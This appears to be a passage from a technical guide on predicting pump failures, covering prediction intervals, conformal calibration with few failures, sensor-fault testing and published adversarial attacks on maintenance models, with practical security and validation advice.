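The pump modelled earlier as a Wiener process had an expected remaining life of 300 days, with a standard deviation of 87. If the crew books replacements for day 300, about 56% of such pumps will fail before then. Booking them for day 180 cuts this to about 5%. The 180 days is a 95% lower bound, meaning that the true remaining life should be longer in 95% of cases. The upper end of the range may help with budgeting, but not with deciding when to replace a pump.

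*Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* therefore recommends removing a compressor when the lower bound reaches the safety threshold, without waiting for the best guess to reach it. A plant that needs two weeks to get a spare pump would order one while the lower bound is still well above two weeks.

A two-sided interval usually splits its misses equally between the two ends. The lower end of a 90% interval is then a 95% lower bound.

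### Uncertainty about the model and variation in the future

The 87 days reflect variation in future wear. Even if the builder knew the pump's average drift and step size exactly, chance would still make it fail earlier or later. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which more training data does not reduce.

Uncertainty about the model, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from having too little data. Suppose the builder estimated the pump's drift as 0.02 a day from 100 daily steps with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimate then has a standard error of 0.1/√100, or 0.01. A true drift of 0.03 would give an expected life of 200 days, and a drift of 0.01 would give 600. More readings would narrow this range.

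| Method | How it produces a range | Uncertainty about the model | Variation in the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Switches off random parts of the network and repeats the prediction many times | Yes, approximately | Only if the network also outputs a spread |
| Deep ensemble | Trains several networks separately and compares their predictions | Yes, approximately | Only if the networks also output a spread |
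| Gaussian process | Predicts from similar training examples, with a wider range where there are few | Yes | Yes, through a noise term that is often constant |
| Quantile regression | Learns a chosen percentile of remaining life directly | No | Yes |

Quantile regression learns a percentile by penalizing overestimates and underestimates differently. For the 5th percentile, it penalizes each hour of overestimation 19 times as heavily as each hour of underestimation.

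A builder can combine both kinds of uncertainty by making each network output a mean and a variance. The total variance is the average of the networks' variances plus the variance of their means. Suppose five networks predict 260, 280, 300, 320 and 340 days, each with a standard deviation of 80 days. The average variance is 6,400 and the variance of the means is 800, so the total is 7,200 and the combined standard deviation is about 85 days. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) describes the same approach with dropout, where the final layer outputs the parameters of a Gaussian or Weibull distribution.

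Some published ranges leave out most of the uncertainty. The "95%" bands in *Toward accurate RUL and SoH estimation using reinforced graph-based physics-informed neural networks* (2025) show only how much predictions differ between training runs, as the paper acknowledges. If every run made the same mistake, the band would be narrow but miss the true value.

*A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics* (Basora, Viens and colleagues, 2023) compared six methods on 21 simulated N-CMAPSS engines. The methods were similarly accurate, with errors (RMSE) of 8.2 to 8.6 flights, but they gave different ranges for their predictions. The ranges from dropout and ensembles were too wide, while those from two of the three Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution for each weight, were too narrow. A single network that output a mean and a variance had the lowest average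 calibration error, although it ignores uncertainty about the model. This may have mattered little because most of the uncertainty in the engines the paper examined came from future variation. Uncertainty about the model would probably be far greater for one trained on a dozen pumps.

### What coverage and width can hide

A builder should check both the width of a prediction interval and its coverage, the share of true values that fall inside it. For a lower bound on how long a machine will last, coverage is the share of machines that last at least as long as their predicted bound.

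Either measure is easy to satisfy alone. If no pump has ever lasted more than 20,000 hours, a prediction of "between 0 and 20,000 hours" has perfect coverage but is useless for planning. An interval of one hour either side of the best guess is narrow but will nearly always miss the actual failure time.

Prediction intervals can also have good average coverage but fail when they matter most. If the intervals contain the true value throughout the first 90% of a pump's life and miss it throughout the last 10%, their coverage is 90%. Coverage is also 90% if the intervals always contain the true value for nine pumps and always miss it for a tenth pump. The builder should therefore report coverage near the end of life and for each machine, as well as the average.

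Errors usually change as failure approaches. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025), the overall RMSE on FD001 was 16 cycles, but it was 19 when more than 80 cycles remained and 5 when 30 or fewer remained. If the errors were Gaussian, a 90% interval based on the overall RMSE would extend 27 cycles either side of the prediction. For an engine with a predicted 30 cycles left, the lower bound would be 3 cycles, whereas using the late-life RMSE would give a lower bound of about 22.

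Narrower ranges near failure are not always right, though. *FedCMAPSS* reports that its models' error bars narrowed towards the end of life, but predictions there tended to be slightly too high. Basora and colleagues found that the Bayesian networks' calibration got sharply worse at the end.

Average coverage can also hide poor coverage under particular operating conditions. *Empirical Calibration and Conditional-Reliability Diagnostics for Bearing RUL Prediction under Operating-Regime Shift* (Yang, Wang and Wang, 2026) tested 90% intervals on ten bearings whose load and speed varied. Average coverage was 90.0%, but coverage at low load and high speed was 66.6%.

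Measured coverage also needs a margin of error. *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (2025) reports a coverage of 95.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 88.3% to 98.7%. If a bound held for 11 of the 12 failed pumps, the measured coverage would be 92%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 62% to nearly 100%. More readings from each pump would not shrink this margin much, because readings from one pump tend to be wrong together. Each of the compressor model's coverage figures, which range from 93% to 97%, comes from many windows of a single compressor, so they are also weaker evidence than they look.

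### Conformal prediction, step by step

Model ranges are often much too narrow, as with the particle filter whose 95% intervals covered 17% of true values on FD001. Conformal prediction corrects such ranges using errors on machines that the model has not seen. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, explain the general method. For a lower bound on remaining life, it goes as follows:

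1. Set aside n failed machines for calibration and train the model on the others.
2. Run the model on each calibration machine and subtract the true remaining life from the prediction. This difference is the score, and a high score means that the prediction was dangerously late.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of misses that the plant will accept.
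4. Subtract that score from every new prediction to get the lower bound.

For a two-sided interval, the builder uses the size of the error as the score, then adds the chosen score to the prediction to get the upper limit and subtracts it to get the lower limit. If the model already gives a range, the score can measure how far the true value lies outside it, and the builder widens the range by the chosen score.

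The method guarantees average coverage of at least 1 − α. If no two scores are equal, coverage exceeds this target by at most 1/(n + 1). The guarantee doesn't require Gaussian errors or a good model, though a bad model will produce wide intervals.

The n calibration machines and the new machine must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new machine's score is then equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks, so the chance that it is no higher than the k-th smallest calibration score is at least k/(n + 1).

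The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an "unlucky" set can give poor coverage for every later case. This matters because a plant normally has only one calibration set, and it matters most when that set is small.

### What twelve pump failures allow

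Suppose the builder trains the model on six of the 12 failed pumps and calibrates it on the other six. Each calibration pump gets one score, taken when the model first predicts that 1,000 hours remain. The pumps actually had 1,150, 1,060, 980, 910, 820 and 690 hours left, so the scores (predicted minus actual hours) are −150, −60, 20, 90, 180 and 310.

The highest score gives a lower bound of 1,000 − 310, or 690 hours, for a new pump at that point. The bound fails only if the new pump's score is the highest of the seven, which has a 1 in 7 chance if the pumps are exchangeable, so coverage is 6/7, or about 86%. For a 95% bound, the formula requires the seventh score in ascending order, but there are only six, so the method gives no finite bound.

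A finite 95% bound needs at least 19 calibration pumps, because 19/20 is 95%. All 19 must have failed, and the builder needs other failures to train the model. At 2.4 failures a year, collecting the 19 for calibration takes about eight years.

The 86% is an average over possible calibration sets. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues show that the coverage from one set follows a beta distribution, and *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives the same result for one-sided bounds. If the bound uses the highest of six pumps' scores, the chance that its true coverage is below c is c⁶, so there is about a 12% chance that it will hold for fewer than 70% of future pumps. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose choosing the score so that the coverage from a single calibration set reaches a target with a stated probability. With six pumps, the plant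 could be 90% confident only that coverage is at least about 68%.

Counting readings instead of pumps doesn't solve the shortage of pumps. Suppose each of the six pumps supplies 800 windows of readings, and its prediction error stays the same throughout its life. When the 4,800 scores are sorted, the top 800 all belong to the pump with the largest error. The formula for 95% coverage picks one of these, giving the same 310 hours as before. The bound is now labeled 95%, but a new pump still has a 1 in 7 chance of having a larger error than all six.

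The bound above applies only when the model first predicts 1,000 hours. If the crew will consult the monitor every week, the builder can instead score each of the six pumps by its largest overestimate at any weekly check. The highest score gives a bound that holds throughout a new pump's life with a probability of 6/7, but this bound will usually be lower than the one above.

Leaving out one pump at a time would yield 12 scores without setting aside any pumps just for calibration. But each score would come from a slightly different model, so the simple ranking argument would no longer apply exactly, and the proven guarantee would be weaker.

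The 12 failures may not represent the fleet either, because the 90 pumps with censored records may wear differently. Any guarantee based on the failed pumps applies only to pumps like them.

### Results on engines and bearings

Robinson (2026), in *Remaining Useful Life Estimation for Aircraft Engines with Risk-Aware Prediction Intervals*, applied a form of conformal prediction called conformalized quantile regression to all four C-MAPSS subsets. This method learns a low and a high percentile of remaining life, then adjusts both using held-out engines. Robinson used gradient boosting to learn the percentiles, while *Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction with Reliable Prediction Intervals* (2026) used an LSTM. Robinson aimed for 90% coverage but allowed two or three times as many misses at the upper end as at the lower end, because an engine that fails before its lower bound is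 more dangerous than one that outlasts its upper bound.

| Subset | Coverage | Average width, cycles | Engines below the lower bound, equal split | Engines below the lower bound, unequal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 92% | 47.6 | 5 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| FD002 | 91% | 50.7 | 16 of 259 | 9 of 259 |
| FD003 | 88% | 42.2 | 8 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| FD004 | 92% | 58.5 | 16 of 248 | 5 of 248 |

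The coverage and width figures are for the unequal split. Across the four subsets, this split cut dangerous misses from 45 to 22 but raised the number of engines that outlasted their upper bound from 22 to 40. It widened the intervals on FD004 by only 4%.

The intervals are still wide for planning, given that Robinson capped remaining life at 125 cycles. Coverage also varied with an engine's remaining life. On FD002 it was 77% for engines with 20 to 40 cycles left, although such figures are uncertain because each group contains few engines.

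Robinson put each engine's data in only one split, but calibrated on several windows per engine. The calibration windows also came from the engines' whole lives, whereas the test used only the last recorded window of each engine. Robinson therefore treats the coverage as a measured result, not an exact guarantee. Each subset had at least 30 calibration engines, so one score per engine would have been enough for a finite 90% or 95% bound.

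Results were less encouraging on real bearings. *Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Remaining Useful Life Prediction Based on Conformal Prediction*, by Wang, Vidal and Pozo, tested 11 laboratory bearings, leaving out one at a time. It used Monte Carlo dropout for the initial ranges, then divided each prediction error by the spread of the dropout predictions to get a conformal score. The final interval is therefore wider where the dropout predictions disagree more.

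Before calibration, intervals meant to contain 95% of true values contained 48%. Afterwards they contained 94% on average, but only 78% and 81% for two bearings. Their average width grew from 0.21 to 0.74, on a scale where remaining life is 1 at the first alarm and 0 at failure. For example, an interval from 0.13 to 0.87 an hour after the alarm puts the bearing's remaining life between nine minutes and almost seven hours.

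Wang and colleagues argue that the interval's extra width correctly reflects how differently the bearings wear. That is reasonable, but an interval can reflect this variation correctly and still be too wide for scheduling maintenance. They also excluded bearings with very irregular wear, for which a plant would most need a reliable warning of uncertainty.

### What happens when conditions change

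Conformal prediction loses its guarantee when the new machines are not exchangeable with the calibration machines, although the software will still print "95%" next to the result. For example, if pumps wear twice as fast at a new speed, errors from the old speed can't be used to work out how much to lower the bound.

Weighted conformal prediction can correct for a change in how common different conditions are. It weights each calibration score by how common that machine's conditions are in service relative to calibration. If a condition is twice as common in service as it was during calibration, its scores count double. This only works if the relation between readings and remaining life stays the same and the calibration machines include the new conditions.

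In the earlier test plan, five of the 12 failed pumps ran at 1,800 rpm. If the plant moves every pump to that speed, the other seven get a weight of zero. Even if all five remaining pumps were available for calibration, the highest coverage with a finite bound would be 5/6, or 83%. If the new speed is 2,000 rpm, no choice of weights can help, because no pump has failed at that speed.

Calibrating separately for each operating regime has the same problem, because a finite 90% bound needs nine failed machines in every regime. Yang and colleagues raised coverage at low load and high speed from 66.6% to 94.1% with a correction that accounted for the regime. They made the correction after seeing the results, so they present it only as a reason to test such methods properly.

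Adaptive conformal prediction learns from its mistakes in service. After each outcome, it replaces the current miss rate α with

α + γ(target − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the bound failed and 0 if it held, and γ sets the size of the correction. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.05, one miss lowers α from 10% to 5.5%, making the next bound more cautious, while each success raises it by half a percentage point. Over many outcomes, the miss rate approaches the target even if conditions keep changing.

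A pump fleet provides few outcomes for checking predictions. At 2.4 failures a year, corrections come every five months on average. Many more outcomes are missing because the crew replaces pumps before the bound expires. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) points out that records from real fleets are largely censored, meaning that they end before the machine fails. If the crew acts early on the monitor's warnings, the monitor will have even fewer failures to learn from.

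### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can refuse to give a prediction when a machine's readings are unlike its training data. It can measure how far the readings are from the training data, much as the PCA detector does, and reject those beyond a limit. It can also reject predictions on which the networks in an ensemble disagree.

It is easy to set the share of familiar readings that such a filter rejects, but the share of unfamiliar readings it misses depends on how they differ from the familiar ones. Suppose familiar values of one feature are Gaussian and the filter rejects the highest 1%, those more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If a new condition raises the average by one standard deviation, the filter misses 91% of the new readings. It misses 63% after a shift of two standard deviations and about 5% after a shift of four. If a new lubricant halves a pump's life without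 changing the readings, the filter rejects no more readings than before.

Basora and colleagues measured how well a model's stated uncertainty warns of poor predictions. Keeping only the more confident predictions lowered the average error for all six methods. The methods also gave wider ranges for a subset of engines that was hard to predict, but the training data included engines from that subset. On three other test engines, whose wear patterns were unlike those in training, all six methods were slightly more confident than on the familiar engines, although their predictions were worse. A filter based on confidence would have tended to keep these less accurate predictions.

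That test had only three unfamiliar engines, so it doesn't give a general miss rate. The builder can measure the miss rate for known changes by leaving a speed or fault mode out of training and counting how many readings from it the filter accepts. The filter also changes which pumps receive predictions, so the builder has to apply it to the calibration pumps before calculating the conformal bound.

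### Checking predictions before anything fails

*Evaluation of Remaining Useful Life Prediction Algorithms* (Roychoudhury, Sheth and Wassar) describes a way to test a predictor without waiting for failures, which is slow. The method treats the machine's current reading as a temporary failure limit and checks whether earlier predictions were correct about when the machine would reach it. This requires only past readings and past predictions.

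Suppose a pump's health indicator was 4 a hundred days ago and is 6 today. The first check compares today's reading with the value forecast a hundred days ago. With a tolerance of 20%, any forecast from 4.8 to 7.2 passes. The second check compares the hundred days the indicator took to reach 6 with the time predicted by the old forecast. With a tolerance of 40%, any prediction from 60 to 140 days passes. The method repeats both checks for other past predictions, usually giving recent ones more weight, and rates the predictor "good" if the weighted share that passes is at least half.

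The researchers tried this on four industrial systems that had not run to failure. For each system, the table shows the weighted share of predictions that passed at one example date.

| System | Forecast of the reading | Time to reach the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gas filter | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Electrical bushing | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Oil heater | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Gas-separation membrane | 1.00 | 0.40 |

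Three of the four systems passed the check on readings, but none passed the check on time. The check on readings can be easy to pass when wear is slow. If the pump's indicator rose from 5 to 6 over the past fifty days, a forecast that it would stay at 5 would be within 20% of today's reading, but it would imply that the pump never reaches 6. A plant that checked only forecasts of readings could therefore trust a predictor that is useless for scheduling replacements.

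Roychoudhury and colleagues assume that wear only increases, that its mechanism does not change, that the sensor is reliable, and that the monitor makes predictions often enough. They say good results are necessary but not sufficient, because a predictor that tracks slow wear correctly can still fail when wear accelerates near the end.

The method also ignores any range that the model gives. A plant could check the range by recording a 90% interval for each pump's indicator one month ahead and counting how often the later reading falls inside it. With 60 pumps, that gives about 720 checks a year, although checks on the same pump are not independent. If well under 90% of the readings fall inside their intervals, the plant could recognize an overconfident forecast long before it had 19 failures. A result near 90% would show only that the intervals work one month ahead, on pumps that have not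 yet failed.

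## Testing against faulty sensors and deliberate manipulation

If a sensor fails, a data-driven model's predictions and stated uncertainty can both be wrong, because the model has no other information about the machine. *Dependability of Sensor Networks for Industrial Prognostics and Health Management* (2017) pointed out that research on remaining useful life (RUL) had assumed that sensors have no faults and networks lose no data. *Multi-Dimensional Entropy for Vibration Data Quality Control in Wind Turbines* (2026) reports that researchers still study quality control for vibration signals far less than the diagnostic models that use them.

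Sensors also wear out, often for the same reasons as the machines they monitor. *Impacts of Sensor Degradation on Measurement Uncertainty in Prognostics and Maintenance Decision-making* (Thai, Do and colleagues, 2025) describes thermocouples that age through mechanical damage and chemical reactions, and piezoelectric sensors whose fibres break under repeated loading. A hot, shaking pump may therefore damage its sensors when the plant most needs their readings.

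### What each sensor fault does

| Sensor fault | Effect on a detector | Effect on an RUL predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Bias (a constant error) | Raises false alarms, or cancels out a real change | Predicts failure too early or too late |
| Drift (a growing error) | Raises more and more false alarms, or slowly hides a fault | Treats the drift as wear, or misses real wear |
| Stuck value | Sees nothing wrong with that sensor alone, but may notice that it no longer moves with the others | Finds no trend and predicts a long life |
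| Dropout (missing readings) | Depends on what the software puts in the gap | The same |
| Clock error | Compares readings from different moments | Misjudges how fast the machine is wearing |
| Replacement by a different type | Sees a sudden, permanent change | Changes its prediction suddenly |

Sensor faults can greatly increase false alarms in the two-sensor pump detector. It raises an alarm when the squared prediction error (SPE) exceeds 0.66, which happens for 1% of healthy readings. If one sensor sticks at its healthy average, about 25% of readings from a healthy pump exceed the limit. If one sensor's clock is so far off that the two sets of readings are no longer related, about 41% do.

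When a sensor drops out, the way the software fills the gap may do more harm than the missing data. Filling it with zeros makes the pump seem to have stopped, repeating the last reading makes the sensor seem stuck, and inserting the healthy average makes a failing pump look healthy.

### Mistaking the sensor for the machine

A learned model can only choose among the explanations it was trained on. If those are "healthy" and several kinds of machine fault, it has to assign a bad sensor's readings to one of them.

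In *Exposing Vulnerabilities*, Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues (2025) removed the vibration sensor from a working factory fan and put it back about 5 mm away, turned by about 15 degrees. A neural network then classified 50.4% of the data as normal and 35.8% as support cracking. Its other two options were bearing fault and impeller unbalancing. Moving the sensor had not cracked anything, so operators who trusted the network might have stopped the fan to look for damage that wasn't there. The experiment covers one fan, but a technician could easily misplace a sensor in the same way when refitting it after routine maintenance.

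Moving a sensor can also make a detector miss real faults. In *Exploring Sound vs Vibration for Robust Fault Detection on Rotating Machinery* (2023), a detector trained on one vibration sensor found 99.9% of the faulty samples from that sensor, but only 29.6% of those from a sensor elsewhere on the same machine. Nearly all its alarms were still correct, so false alarms would not have alerted operators to the problem.

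### A drifting sensor on one pump

Suppose the sensor at the near bearing of a healthy pump starts to read too high, and the error grows each week by 0.1 standard deviations of its healthy readings. After five weeks, about 7% of readings exceed the SPE limit, or about 12 a week instead of the usual two. After 20 weeks, 97% do. These alarms show that the two sensors disagree, but a worn near bearing could produce the same pattern. The crew can find out whether the sensor or the bearing is at fault by taking a reading at the same spot with a portable instrument.

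If the fault is in an amplifier that both sensors share, the two readings rise together. SPE then stays normal, and the pump seems to be working harder than usual.

Drift can mislead an RUL predictor more seriously. In the earlier example, a worn pump's health indicator is at 4 and rises by 0.02 a day. The pump fails when the indicator reaches 10, so it has 300 days left. Suppose the indicator comes from one sensor, which begins to drift by 0.01 a day, and the builder estimates the wear rate from the last 100 days. The table shows the result after 100 days of drift.

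| | Accurate sensor | Sensor drifting up | Sensor drifting down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Apparent wear per day | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Predicted remaining life | 200 days | 100 days | 500 days |
| True remaining life | 200 days | 200 days | 200 days |

The upward drift wastes up to 100 days of the pump's life. With the downward drift, the pump fails 300 days before the predicted date. A downward drift of 0.02 a day would completely cancel the effect of wear on the sensor's readings, and the monitor would never predict a failure.

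### A fault-injection test

The builder can test for these problems by adding artificial sensor faults to recorded data. The records should come from pumps held out of training and include both healthy periods and the last weeks before failure. The machine's true condition stays the same, so any change in the model's output comes from the sensor fault.

| Fault | Change to the recorded data | Sizes |
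|---|---|---|
| Bias, up and down | Add a constant | 0.5, 1 and 3 healthy standard deviations |
| Drift, up and down | Add an error that grows over three months | Ends at 0.5, 1 and 3 standard deviations |
| Lost sensitivity or a different sensor | Multiply the raw readings | By 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 |
| Stuck value | Repeat one reading | For a day, a week and a month |
| Dropout | Delete readings and let the plant's own software fill the gap | 10%, 50% and 100% of a week |
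| Clock error | Shift the timestamps | By a minute, an hour and a day |

These sizes are a starting point, and the plant should adjust them to match the errors it finds when it calibrates its sensors. The builder applies each fault to the near sensor, then the far sensor, then both. That makes 72 tests for each pump and 864 for the 12 failed pumps. A computer can run them quickly, but they still cover only 12 failures.

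For each test, the builder records the false alarms, the missed failures, the change in predicted life and the time taken to detect the sensor fault. Deployment should stop if an undetected sensor fault of plausible size hides a failing pump until the crew has too little time to replace it. A fault that only causes false alarms matters less if the plant uses the monitor as extra advice, but it may still lead staff to ignore the alarms.

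Two benchmarks from 2026 show why models should be tested against faulty sensors and deliberate manipulation before one is chosen. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) added eight kinds of sensor fault to four real datasets. On wind turbine data, two models forecast power output slightly better than a third when the sensors worked, but the third had the lowest error when each model was tested on the fault that increased its error most.

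In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) tested models that estimate one quantity from other sensors, such as a battery's charge from its voltage, current and temperature. They used nine datasets and ten kinds of fault, affecting one sensor at a time. Every model did no better than a constant prediction in at least one test. A stuck sensor raised the error most, by 92% on average. Gradient boosting was more robust than most of the neural networks. Its error rose by 28% in one version, compared with 72% for a transformer.

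Neither benchmark tests predictions of remaining useful life, and both add one fault at a time. Windmann and colleagues warn that their scores cannot be used to certify safety, and they recommend testing a model on faults recorded on the system where it will run.

### Why random noise misses the worst case

Adding random noise, as Salinas-Camus and colleagues did with the turbofan data, is a much weaker test. Random errors mostly cancel out, but a faulty sensor or an attacker can push many readings in the direction that does the most harm.

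Suppose a model predicts a machine's remaining useful life from a week of hourly readings, 168 in total, and lowers its estimate by 10 hours for each standard deviation added to any one reading. Independent random errors of 0.1 standard deviations typically change the prediction by about 13 hours (10 × 0.1 × √168). If every reading is 0.1 standard deviations too high, the prediction falls by 168 hours (10 × 0.1 × 168). Even many repeated tests with random noise of the same size almost certainly would not produce a drop that large.

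In this simple model, the worst case is an ordinary calibration error. In a neural network, the most harmful change may raise some readings and lower others. Someone who knows the network can calculate this change from the gradients, which show how the output responds to each input. Researchers call the altered readings an adversarial example.

### Published attacks on maintenance models

Early studies used the simulated C-MAPSS engines. *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things* (2019) examined how continuous and temporary tampering with sensor data affected three kinds of neural network. *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (2020) used gradients to make networks predict too much or too little remaining life on 37 engines from FD001. It also tested whether changes calculated for one network worked on the others, because an attacker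 might not have access to the network in use. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based Prognostics*, Basak, Rathore and colleagues (2021) found a single change that raises the error on any input, so an attacker would not have to calculate a new one each time.

*Cyber-attack resilient data-driven approaches for early fault prediction system for wind turbines* (Tusher, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) uses 11 months of data from a real 3-megawatt turbine. Its models predict whether a fault will occur in 30 minutes. The simulated attacker can falsify wind-speed readings but needs no knowledge of the model. In the mixed attack below, the team raised values by 40% or 80% in about 40% of the test data, partly in short runs and partly in isolated spikes.

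| Model | Accuracy, unaltered data | Values raised by 40% | Values raised by 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 94.3% | 85.9% | 80.4% |
| LSTM with autoencoder | 90.1% | 89.4% | 88.9% |
| LSTM with adversarial training | 94.3% | 94.0% | 93.7% |
| Gradient boosting | 99.0% | 97.7% | 96.1% |
| Gradient boosting with adversarial training | 99.0% | 97.7% | 96.1% |

The LSTM lost up to 14 percentage points and gradient boosting only three. The abstract mentions a 28% fall in recall, the share of faults found, but the largest fall in the detailed results is 14 points. The changes to the sensor readings are also very large. An 80% error in wind speed should be easy to spot by comparing it with the turbine's power output or the wind speed at the next turbine. Faults followed only 1.1% of the original readings, and the team added synthetic examples until there were as many readings followed by faults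 as not, so the accuracies are a poor guide to how often the models would raise false alarms in service.

An attacker can also interfere with training. When several airlines train a model together without sharing their raw data, one compromised member can submit harmful updates. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports that a combined defence cut the success rate of such attacks to 2.8% but slightly reduced accuracy. A plant that trains only on data from its own pumps doesn't have this problem, but it still has to protect its stored records.

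### How realistic the threat is

Most of these experiments give the attacker an advantage. *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* (2024) notes that adversarial changes are easy to make when someone can edit a model's input directly, but much harder in the physical world. *Black box adversarial examples via frequency distortion against fault diagnosis systems* criticizes earlier work for assuming that attackers know details of the model that they often cannot get.

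Some people have both the access and a motive to manipulate the monitoring. A contractor who earns money from each replacement could profit from false alarms. A manager under pressure to keep production running might want to hide real alarms, and a saboteur might want to cause damage that looks like ordinary wear. All of them would find it simpler to loosen a sensor, raise an alarm limit or switch off the notifications than to construct an adversarial example.

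An outsider who breaks into the plant's network may also have easier ways to do harm, such as stopping the pumps. Tusher and colleagues cite two real attacks, one that disrupted communication with wind sites in Utah and one that cut off electricity in Ukraine. The attackers did not set out to fool a maintenance model in either case.

For most plants, accidental sensor faults are therefore the more urgent problem. Ordinary security should come before special training of the model:

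- Keep the sensor network separate from the office network and the internet.
- Give each person their own account, and remove contractors' access when their work ends.
- Log every change to sensors, alarm limits and software, and have a second person review it.
- Authenticate sensor messages, so that the monitor rejects data from an unknown device.

Authentication does not protect against someone moving a sensor, because the device is still genuine and only its readings are misleading. A protective trip with its own sensor and wiring limits damage from both tampering and accidents.

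### Defences and their limits

**Range and rate checks** reject readings that are impossible or that change too fast. They work well for broken wires and sudden jumps, and a similar check can detect a sensor whose readings never vary. Range and rate checks are nearly useless against slow drift. A sensor that drifts by 0.1 standard deviations a week changes by only 0.0006 standard deviations an hour, far less than its normal variation.

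Redundant sensors reveal drift when their readings diverge. Two sensors can show that something is wrong, but not which one is faulty. Adding a third lets the plant use the median reading, which one faulty sensor can barely change. However, three sensors of the same type exposed to the same heat may drift together, and a shared amplifier or clock can affect them all.

**Reconstruction** estimates one sensor's reading from the others. On the healthy pump, where the sensors have a correlation of 0.9, the best estimate of the standardized near reading is 0.9 times the far one. The estimate's error has a standard deviation of 0.44, so a three-sigma limit would detect a sensor error of more than about 1.3 standard deviations. But damage to the near bearing also makes the two readings differ, and if the software replaced the near reading with the estimate, it would erase the evidence of that damage.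 Someone should check the sensor before the software overwrites a mismatched reading.

Tusher and colleagues similarly used an autoencoder to clean the data before it reached the LSTM. This helped under attack but lowered accuracy on unaltered data by four points.

**Input dropout** hides all readings from randomly chosen sensors during training, so that the model learns to work without them. Brandt and colleagues combined it with a simulated fault detector that replaced a faulty sensor's readings with their training average. With faulty sensors, the model's error rose by only 3% on average. However, their results imply that its error with working sensors was about a quarter higher than the ordinary transformer's. The method also depends on identifying the faulty sensor and on having others that carry similar information, and a pump with two vibration sensors has few others to rely on.

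**Adversarial training** adds altered data to the training set. In Brandt and colleagues' tests, it cut the transformer's average rise in error under sensor faults from 72% to 25%. Most of that drop reflects worse performance with working sensors, where error rose by about a third. Error with faulty sensors fell by only 3%. Windmann and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the relative harm from faults on two datasets, including the wind turbine's, but increased it on road-traffic data. In the turbine attack study, it helped the LSTM a great deal against the kinds of attack used in training, and the LSTM's accuracy also stayed above 90% under a random attack not included in training. Adversarial training made no difference to gradient boosting under the mixed attack.

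**Physical plausibility checks** need only general knowledge of wear. Damage does not reverse without a repair, so a pump's predicted life should not keep rising. In the drift example, the prediction rose from 300 to 500 days over 100 days with no repair, which should make the crew suspect the sensor. A fixed range check would miss this because 500 days is a normal prediction for a healthy pump. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested a check that compares each prediction with the machine's earlier ones, and it wrongly rejected 2.7% of normal C-MAPSS windows. At that rate, weekly checks on 60 pumps would give about 84 false rejections a year.

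Slow drift can pass even this check. If the sensor drifts down by only 0.004 a day, the prediction after 100 days is 275 days when the true figure is 200. The predicted life has fallen, as it should, but by 25 days instead of 100. A stricter rule could require it to fall by about one day per day, but a 75-day discrepancy is within the original forecast's standard deviation of 87 days. To find a drift that small, the plant has to calibrate the sensor or compare it with another instrument.

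## Showing with few failures that the monitor is reliable enough

Even if a monitor passes every test on faulty sensors and new speeds, plant staff still have to decide whether it catches enough failures to justify fewer inspections. With only 12 failures on record, detecting all of them is weaker evidence of reliability than most people expect.

### What a perfect score proves

Suppose the monitor gives usable warning of all 12 recorded pump failures, and each time the builder has kept that pump out of the training data. The detection rate in this test is 100%, but the true rate could be lower. A monitor that catches only 80% of failures would still have a 0.8¹², or about 7%, chance of catching all 12.

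If the monitor catches each failure with probability p, independently of the others, it catches all n with probability pⁿ. By the usual convention, the builder rules out any p that makes this result less than 5% likely. Setting pⁿ = 0.05 gives the lower bound

p = 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 12 this is 0.78, so the plant can be 95% confident only that the monitor detects at least 78% of failures. The number of failures needed to show a detection rate of at least p is n = ln 0.05 / ln p, rounded up, provided the monitor catches them all. If it catches all n, the miss rate is at most about 3/n, with the same confidence.

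| Detection rate to prove | Failures needed with no miss | Failures needed with one miss | Years at 2.4 failures a year, no miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 12 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 25 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 125 |

One miss raises the number of failures needed by more than half, because the calculation must now include the chance of exactly one miss. The lower bound p now solves pⁿ + npⁿ⁻¹(1 − p) = 0.05. If the monitor catches 11 of the 12 pumps, the bound falls from 78% to 66%. A miss caused by something like a loose cable still counts, because the cable is part of the monitor and may come loose again. If the builder fixes the fault and retests on the same 12 failures, the second test is no longer on unseen data.

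The 78% bound also holds only if future failures come in the same mix as past ones. In the earlier test plan, eight of the 12 failures were worn bearings and four were eroded impellers. Catching all eight bearing failures gives a lower bound of 69% for bearings, and catching all four impeller failures gives 47% for impellers. No seal has failed on record, so the data give no bound for seals. The 12 failures may also not be independent. If three bearings failed because of one bad batch of grease, they count for little more than one failure.

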